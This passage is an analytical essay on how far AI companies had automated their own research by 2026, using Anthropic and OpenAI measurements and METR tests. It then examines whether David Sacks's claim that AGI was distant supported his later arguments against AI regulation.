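*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have published most about this use of AI, both released measurements that September.

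Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90%, and it reached AL5 in none of the work Anthropic measured.

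IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic produced the figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

An obvious weakness is that an AI was grading AI's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged this risk. The list of tasks may also overstate Claude's share. If people take on extra jobs because AI has made them easier, those jobs count toward the total even though nobody would have done them before. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for grading errors alone to explain.

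OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, the company's agents ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

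These agents still depended on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents wrote. People set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had likewise reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remained much worse at choosing goals.

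That weakness may be shrinking. One of Anthropic's tests compares Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. The Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans about half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Choosing a sensible next step is easier than choosing a research programme, but it is part of the judgement that people still supplied.

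### From more work to faster progress

Measures of how much work AI does are a poor guide to how fast research moves. Anthropic's index doesn't claim to measure working time. If it did, and the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time while everything else went on as before, research would run 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower because people have to check the results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

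Counting AI workers exaggerates the effect even more. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Anthropic had reached the middle stage by August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were running at once on its busiest internal platform. Nothing suggests that its research had sped up proportionally. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. But that is a high bar, and a 1.8-fold speedup would also fall short of it.

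Tests of AI working alone on research have been disappointing. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues described two such attempts in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they fit Anthropic's own view that Claude was better at running experiments than at judging their value.

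METR tried a task with a much clearer measure of success, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that METR very roughly estimated the cost of each further 1% at about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026 with up to $10,000 to spend, but made only small contributions. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

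Optimising an algorithm ought to suit AI, because a program can immediately check whether training got faster. But by March people had already found most of the easy gains, and many researchers had observed that AI agents were finding only easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit saves a lot of labour at first and less later, so agents like these would speed up AI development temporarily.

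OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates on its own researchers' tasks had generally increased between January and July, but the technology writer Ramez Naam read an OpenAI chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's staff were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. They had far more chips, however, so AI can't account for the whole increase.

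### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful public attempt to answer this question. They asked how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on the ECI, and how large that gain would have to be for the loop to sustain itself:

r × (proportional gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

In past models, the score rose by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grew by a factor of about 2.7, so doubling algorithmic efficiency should add about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which requires each point to increase it by roughly 15%.

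To estimate the gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By April 2026, Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be strengthening.

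The fourfold figure is very likely too high. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research for relying on another staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in estimating how much AI helps them. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% a point. Making staff four times as productive also would not quadruple research, because research needs chips as well. If labour counts for a third of the total, quadrupling it raises research effort by about 60%, or 3% a point.

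Other assumptions would reverse the conclusion. If r is 2.1, as Ho's tenfold estimate implies, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimated from Anthropic's survey. The 9% is also an average, and the return may have risen recently. If AI had brought no benefit over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight, the recent return would be 17%, above the threshold even if r is 1. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. It is unlikely to have done that unless it thought AI had become much more useful, though the share may have started out tiny.

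"Not yet" is a reasonable but weak best guess. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR's later estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic makes such an acceleration somewhat more likely. But a company can work much faster than before without accelerating further, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the feedback loop sustains itself.

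### What people inside the companies said

Amodei made the strongest public claim that a loop had begun, writing in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, though it was not yet fully autonomous, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer and that companies should slow down. The best public model was still on trend on the ECI when he wrote, but by November the leaders were about four months ahead of trend.

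Amodei sees unreleased models and internal records that outsiders don't, which is a good reason to take him seriously. His company was also preparing to go public, and investors may like to hear that its product is improving itself. But he was calling for a slowdown, and so was Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at his main competitor, OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki warned of growing dangers from faster progress and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wrote in the same week that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

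Their companies' predictions are for the next two years or so. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported in September on a paper by more than 20 researchers. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations had AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. None of these dates has arrived, and a company's own target is weaker evidence than a forecast by someone with no financial stake.

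Anthropic has also begun to limit its use of new models in research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this absurdly little. Even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of a takeoff from dangerous levels of capability, which he considered optimistic, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days, and staff could keep using the previous model throughout. He is right that such a pause would barely slow a loop that had really started. But Anthropic evidently expects its newest models to matter to its research, a claim that would have been hard to support in August 2025.

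### A loop without AGI

A self-sustaining loop in which AI speeds up its own development could begin well before AGI. AGI could also arrive without such a loop, since AI might eventually match people across most intellectual work if its capability kept rising at the present steady rate.

The loop needs only the skills that go into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and they think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would be concentrated in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. The models of autumn 2026 already fit this pattern. Their proofs of famous conjectures had been announced, but they still produced office work that Epoch would not have accepted.

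A faster loop might widen that difference for a while, because better algorithms don't supply the data that models need to learn messier jobs. But automated researchers optimising for benchmarks might discover how to make models that learn from very few examples and keep learning after training ends. Progress in AI research could then quickly make models better at most other work.

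## What was the claim used to argue for, and did Sacks keep to it?

About two weeks after Sacks wrote that the Doomers were wrong, he used that claim to argue that fear of a rapid takeoff had led people to propose unnecessary laws, and that governments could now think about AI more calmly. He continued to oppose such laws throughout 2026, but he talked less about whether AGI was near and more about China, censorship and the duties of AI companies.

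### From forecast to policy

In the late-August episode of All-In, Sacks said that the belief that AGI was two or three years away had caused "a huge backlash", with a thousand bills in state legislatures. He named only one, California's SB 1047 (the machine-made transcript garbles the number), which he said would have imposed a tremendous amount of new regulation. Now that the belief was fading, he thought "a more normal logic" could guide both investment and policy.

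Sacks didn't explain what normal logic would permit. Governments regulate cars, medicines and electrical wiring, so calling AI a normal technology doesn't rule out safety laws. He probably meant that legislators should respond to problems they can observe instead of ones they imagine.

SB 1047 fits his account fairly well. California's legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to guard against catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure. Many of its supporters worried about superintelligence. But the case for the bill didn't depend on a takeoff, because a model far short of AGI could help someone carry out such an attack.

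Many state laws had even less to do with a takeoff. Colorado made AI developers liable when their models discriminate. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), Sacks objected to that law in December 2025 on free-speech grounds. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about AI risk, said that most people feared cheating, bias and job loss rather than extinction. If he is right, disproving the takeoff story would remove the reason for only some of the thousand bills.

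Sacks also favoured open-weight models, looser controls on the export of AI chips to China, and federal action to override state AI laws. There is little evidence that he justified these positions by saying AGI was far away. He mentioned none of them in his argument about "normal logic". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes him as a vocal proponent of loosening the chip controls, but does not attribute this to his views on AGI. In his August post he expected open-weight models to succeed because they were cheap. In its summary of his November interview, a16z called open source America's "secret weapon", which is an argument about competition between countries. His case against state laws was also mainly about competition.

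Zvi complained that officials were using the supposed disproof of imminent AGI to make policy as if AGI were certainly decades away, and that Sacks was repeating the chipmaker Nvidia's talking points almost word for word. Zvi may have been right about the administration's thinking, but he quoted no statement in which Sacks defended chip sales by arguing that AGI was distant.

Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that by November 2025 Sacks was also blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the fact that so many people still feared AI. He meant a group of wealthy donors, mostly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI's existential risks to a small circle of donors. He also cited a survey in which 83% of people in China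 but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The money is real, but the survey is weak evidence that it changed public opinion. Two months later Sacks himself said that optimism about AI was much lower across Western countries, which suggests broader causes than a group of donors trying to influence the American debate. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognised. Adelstein made the more basic objection that a risk doesn't become less serious because rich people worry about it. For the same reason, Sacks's critics can't refute his argument by pointing to his investments.

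### Would distant AGI justify these policies?

If Sacks was right and AGI is decades away, that weakens the case for laws against a machine escaping human control, but not the case for laws against discrimination or AI-assisted hacking. A long timeline is also a poor reason for Congress to override state law. The best argument for a single federal rulebook is that companies would otherwise have to comply with as many as fifty different ones, which would be a nuisance whenever AGI arrived.

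The date matters more for chip exports. If AI chips remain useful for about five years, buyers will have retired most of those sold in 2025 by 2030. Those chips could greatly affect who builds AGI if someone builds it in 2028, but they would make little difference if it comes in 2045. A long race also gives exports more time to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, which is one of the main arguments for selling to them. Distant AGI would therefore help the case for looser controls, although a government might still want to keep the chips from China's armed forces.

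Open-weight models are harder to judge because their developers can't recall them. If AGI is distant, publishing today's models carries little risk of an uncontrollable superintelligence. But anyone who has downloaded a model that is dangerously good at hacking can keep using it, however far off AGI is.

A policymaker also doesn't know the date and has to act on probabilities. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks it matters little whether the middle estimate for AGI is six years or fifteen. In a passage Zvi quotes, he wrote that AGI within ten years was likely enough "to warrant strong action". He also thought it was hard to confidently rule out things "go[ing] crazy" within three.

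A simple model shows why he cares more about the chance of a very early date than about the median. Suppose a precaution costs c, and saves b if AI research becomes fully automated within three years. If p is the chance of that happening, the precaution is worth its cost when

p × b > c

If the precaution cost $10 billion and would save $200 billion if needed (both figures are invented), it would be worthwhile if the chance of needing it were above 5%.

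| Forecaster | Median date | Chance within three years | Expected saving | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 years away | 3% | $6 billion | No |
| B | 15 years away | 10% | $20 billion | Yes |
| C | 6 years away | 10% | $20 billion | Yes |

Forecasters B and C should make the same decision even though their medians are nine years apart, and A should make a different one despite having the same median as B. A more drastic measure needs a higher probability to be worthwhile. If it cost $60 billion and saved as much as the milder one, it would be worthwhile only above a 30% chance. A government should then reject it at 20% and adopt it at 50%. Greenblatt thought that this change in probability should alter people's strategy.

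Taken too far, this reasoning could justify almost any precaution, because someone can always imagine a larger disaster. Sacks could also say that regulation would do much more harm than the example assumes, since it might let China overtake the United States. That objection is serious, and it is stronger if AGI is near, because falling behind would matter most just before the technology became decisive. So even a substantial chance that AGI is near doesn't show that every safety law is a good idea.

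A modest chance of near AGI counts against making no preparations. Testing new models and reporting accidents are small burdens compared with halting development, and a government can drop these requirements if they prove useless. The same chance counts against selling China large numbers of advanced chips, because nobody can take them back if the forecast turns out to be wrong. It has much less bearing on whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

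Sacks would have needed to show that AGI within a few years was very unlikely, and his evidence from 2025 didn't show that. Zvi illustrated the problem with a prediction by Jason Calacanis, Sacks's podcast co-host, that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030. Zvi thought this was nonsense unless superintelligence came first. He asked whether Sacks considered the prediction already disproven and, if not, how he could be confident that AGI was far away. Calacanis soon spoke of 2035 instead, and Sacks isn't responsible for his co-host's claims, but a consistent sceptic would have had to reject the prediction.

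Greenblatt also thought people making the case for AI risk should argue less about dates and much more about the speed of takeoff. Sacks did discuss takeoff, so he at least addressed the more important question.

### January 2026: pessimism and the race with China

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Sacks said he feared a "fit of pessimism". Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports that Sacks was worried about heavy regulation, including a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt data centre construction. Sacks told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that America might lose the AI race if its states had 1,200 different AI laws.

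His target was the same as in August, when he had said that legislators believed a false forecast. But now he argued that their laws would hold America back, which could be true whether the forecast was right or wrong. Trump's December order against state AI laws had relied on similar reasoning, that American companies must be free to innovate if the country was to dominate AI.

The figure of 1,200 also needs some care, because most bills never pass. In August he had spoken of a thousand bills, and at Davos he was describing what might happen if legislatures passed them.

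### June: a cyber weapon and a moral panic

By then the administration had become more interested in safety testing, largely because of Anthropic's Mythos, the model with unusual hacking ability. In February 2025 Vice President Vance had told a Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer reported in May 2026 that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models, much like the Biden-era policy that Trump had abolished. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. Trump then signed an order creating a voluntary system for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't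 check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, and access returned about three weeks later.

Sacks left his White House job in March and discussed the subject on the television programme *Kudlow* in June. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and acknowledged that it raised serious security concerns. But he also said there was "almost like a moral panic" around AI. He compared the fear of AI to the fear of climate change, said he saw very little evidence of an "imminent catastrophe", and promised to remain open to evidence of an actual problem.

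These remarks are compatible if the catastrophe he had in mind was a takeoff or mass unemployment. A model can be dangerous in a hacker's hands without being close to AGI. But the concession weakens his August 2025 argument that the laws were a response to fantasies about AI. Less than a year later he accepted that a real model had a dangerous ability, so at least one reason for safety testing was not a fantasy.

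He was less careful about jobs. American employers had added about 172,000 jobs in May, twice as many as economists expected, and Sacks attributed much of this to AI. A month's total can't show that, because AI could be creating jobs building data centres while eliminating office jobs, and employers might have hired more people for unrelated reasons.

He also warned that America could lose to China if it created "an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that would have to approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He estimated America's lead at six to nine months, close to Epoch AI's average of seven months. "So really, every month counts," he said. He wanted a single federal rulebook and was willing to compromise with Congress to get it.

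Sacks's reaction to the Commerce Department's action is hard to reconcile with his dislike of government approval. On 13 June he wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", which Freedom Bunker describes as making the administration's case. Anthropic said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. The order took two leading models away from all their users for weeks, much as a refusal by an FDA for AI might have done, though Sacks could argue that an emergency order about national security differs from a permanent agency.

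### August: a "DMV for AI"

In August Sacks argued with Amodei on X. The investor Gavin Baker had claimed on the All-In podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world, and Anthropic denied the claim outright. In the exchange, Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, in which a large company supports rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

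Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Amodei's defence that many of the rules Anthropic supported exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets. He wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks. The exemptions answer much of the complaint about small startups, but they do less for a new company that wants to train a frontier model, since it would have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic with fewer lawyers.

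Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI". Americans renew their driving licences at their state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which is notorious for long queues. He expected similar queues for testing models, while Chinese companies faced no such delay.

How much harm a queue would do depends on its length. If every American model waited a month for approval while its developer kept working on the next one, each model would reach customers a month late, and a seven-month lead over China would shrink to six. The delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next, so the lead would keep shrinking only if the queue kept getting longer or if lost revenue slowed companies' research. A review of about ten months, the FDA's usual target for an ordinary new drug, would eliminate the whole lead in released products. Sacks's argument is therefore strong against a process like the one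 for medicines, but much weaker against a few weeks of testing.

Kahn thought Sacks had offered a false choice between regulation and competition. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to obey many rules. The comparison is imperfect, since those restaurants aren't in a strategic race with China's. China is unlikely to copy an American licensing system, but Kahn noted that it already has some AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, that are stricter than America's.

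In a post that Kahn also quotes, Sacks wrote that Amodei thought the most advanced AI was too powerful to share widely, while Sacks's side thought it "too powerful to centralize". A year earlier, Sacks had called AGI overhyped. He still worried about concentrated power, but he now expressed that worry by stressing how powerful AI was.

### September: risks that companies can manage

In September Amodei and Sam Altman called for the industry to slow down, and a former Anthropic researcher accused both their companies of gambling with people's lives. Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic," and said politicians had a reason to amplify the fear before an election. He thought the risks "can be managed" and wanted to "proceed safely". He said China would race ahead if America paused all development.

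In 2025, Sacks had argued for calm because the dangerous scenario wasn't happening. His new reason was that companies could handle the danger, which might be true even if AGI were two years away. Judging that claim requires evidence of how well the companies' safeguards work, which their similar benchmark scores don't provide.

He also said developers were responsible for making their products safe, and that those who couldn't should step aside for people who could. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said. Taken literally, this is a demanding rule, because a company that doubted its control over a new model would have to stop. But Sacks didn't want the government to enforce it, so each company would decide whether it had met the standard, despite having the most to gain from continuing.

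His point about China creates another difficulty. If every American developer concluded that it couldn't control the next generation of models and stopped, China could still race ahead, and Sacks would have to choose between his rule and his objection to a pause. He seems to assume that someone in America will always be able to build the models safely, which Amodei and others were unsure about.

His views weren't always the administration's either. In October 2026, Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* linked to a Daily Beast article about a rift over AI policy between Sacks and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. Sacks's remarks that autumn can't be treated as a statement of White House policy.

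### November: superintelligence in the hands of the state

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. In an All-In episode released four days later, Sacks said there was a 100% chance that they would make a major push for AI legislation. Freedom Bunker quotes him as expecting a federal department that would approve every frontier model, and regulators whose first demand would be that developers suppress "disinformation". He thought this would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence".

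Freedom Bunker is partisan, but it quoted the podcast accurately in 2025. It also reproduces a post by the X account Fireside Alpha that contains the same phrase, though both may have taken the words from a single clip. Freedom Bunker includes a qualification that a hostile summary might have dropped. When Calacanis asked about a future in which only the government could use the tools, Sacks said he didn't think it would go that far.

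He had good reason to expect legislation. Michigan's newly elected senator, Abdul El-Sayed, had campaigned for a safety agency that could block releases and order shutdowns. Two leading Republicans, Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, were also negotiating a bill with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. It would let the government block models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court.

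Sacks had less evidence that such a system would become a censorship regime. He pointed to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies during the pandemic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, called that pressure "unacceptable and wrong" in 2025, so the worry has some basis. Platformer reported that Trump's critics had the same worry about him, fearing that his officials would refuse to release models they considered "woke". Both sides have a reason to want narrow powers and appeals to a court, but neither has shown that safety testing must lead to censorship.

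Sacks's use of the word "superintelligence" is more surprising, because in August 2025 he had treated the idea as a kind of magic. In November 2026 he said that the new regime would be "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence here". He gave no date, and he may have meant only very capable AI. But he was discussing laws that the next Congress might pass, so if he meant the word literally, he was allowing that superintelligence could arrive soon enough to matter to those laws.

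### Did he withdraw the claim?

Sacks neither withdrew the 2025 claim nor repeated it in full in any of these statements. He came closest to reaffirming it in June, when he said there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe. That is closer to what he had said in May 2025, before he declared the Doomers wrong. In the remarks CBS News published in September, he didn't revisit whether AI had begun to improve itself, although the companies had by then reported a great deal of automated research.

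His opposition to an approval agency, his concern about China and his fear of concentrated power hardly changed. But most of the arguments he used in 2026 no longer needed AGI to be far away:

| Sacks's argument | Does it need AGI to be distant? |
|---|---|
| Takeoff stories led to unnecessary laws (August 2025) | Yes, for laws aimed at a takeoff |
| There is little evidence of an imminent catastrophe (June 2026) | Partly, since other catastrophes are possible |
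| Slow approvals would help China (June and August 2026) | No |
| AI is too powerful to centralise (August 2026) | No |
| Companies can manage the risks (September 2026) | No, though near AGI would make this harder |
| Regulators could use approvals to censor AI (November 2026) | No |

A politician can change his reasons without being inconsistent, and someone can believe both that AGI is distant and that regulation would help China. But "every month counts" doesn't fit easily with "a more normal technology race". In an ordinary race, a company that falls a month behind can usually catch up. A month matters far more if AI is about to give the leader a decisive advantage, as the people Sacks had called Doomers believed it might. He could answer that countries also lose normal technology races, because customers who adopt a rival's products may never come back. That is a fair reason to keep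 any delay short, but it doesn't show that a single month would be decisive.
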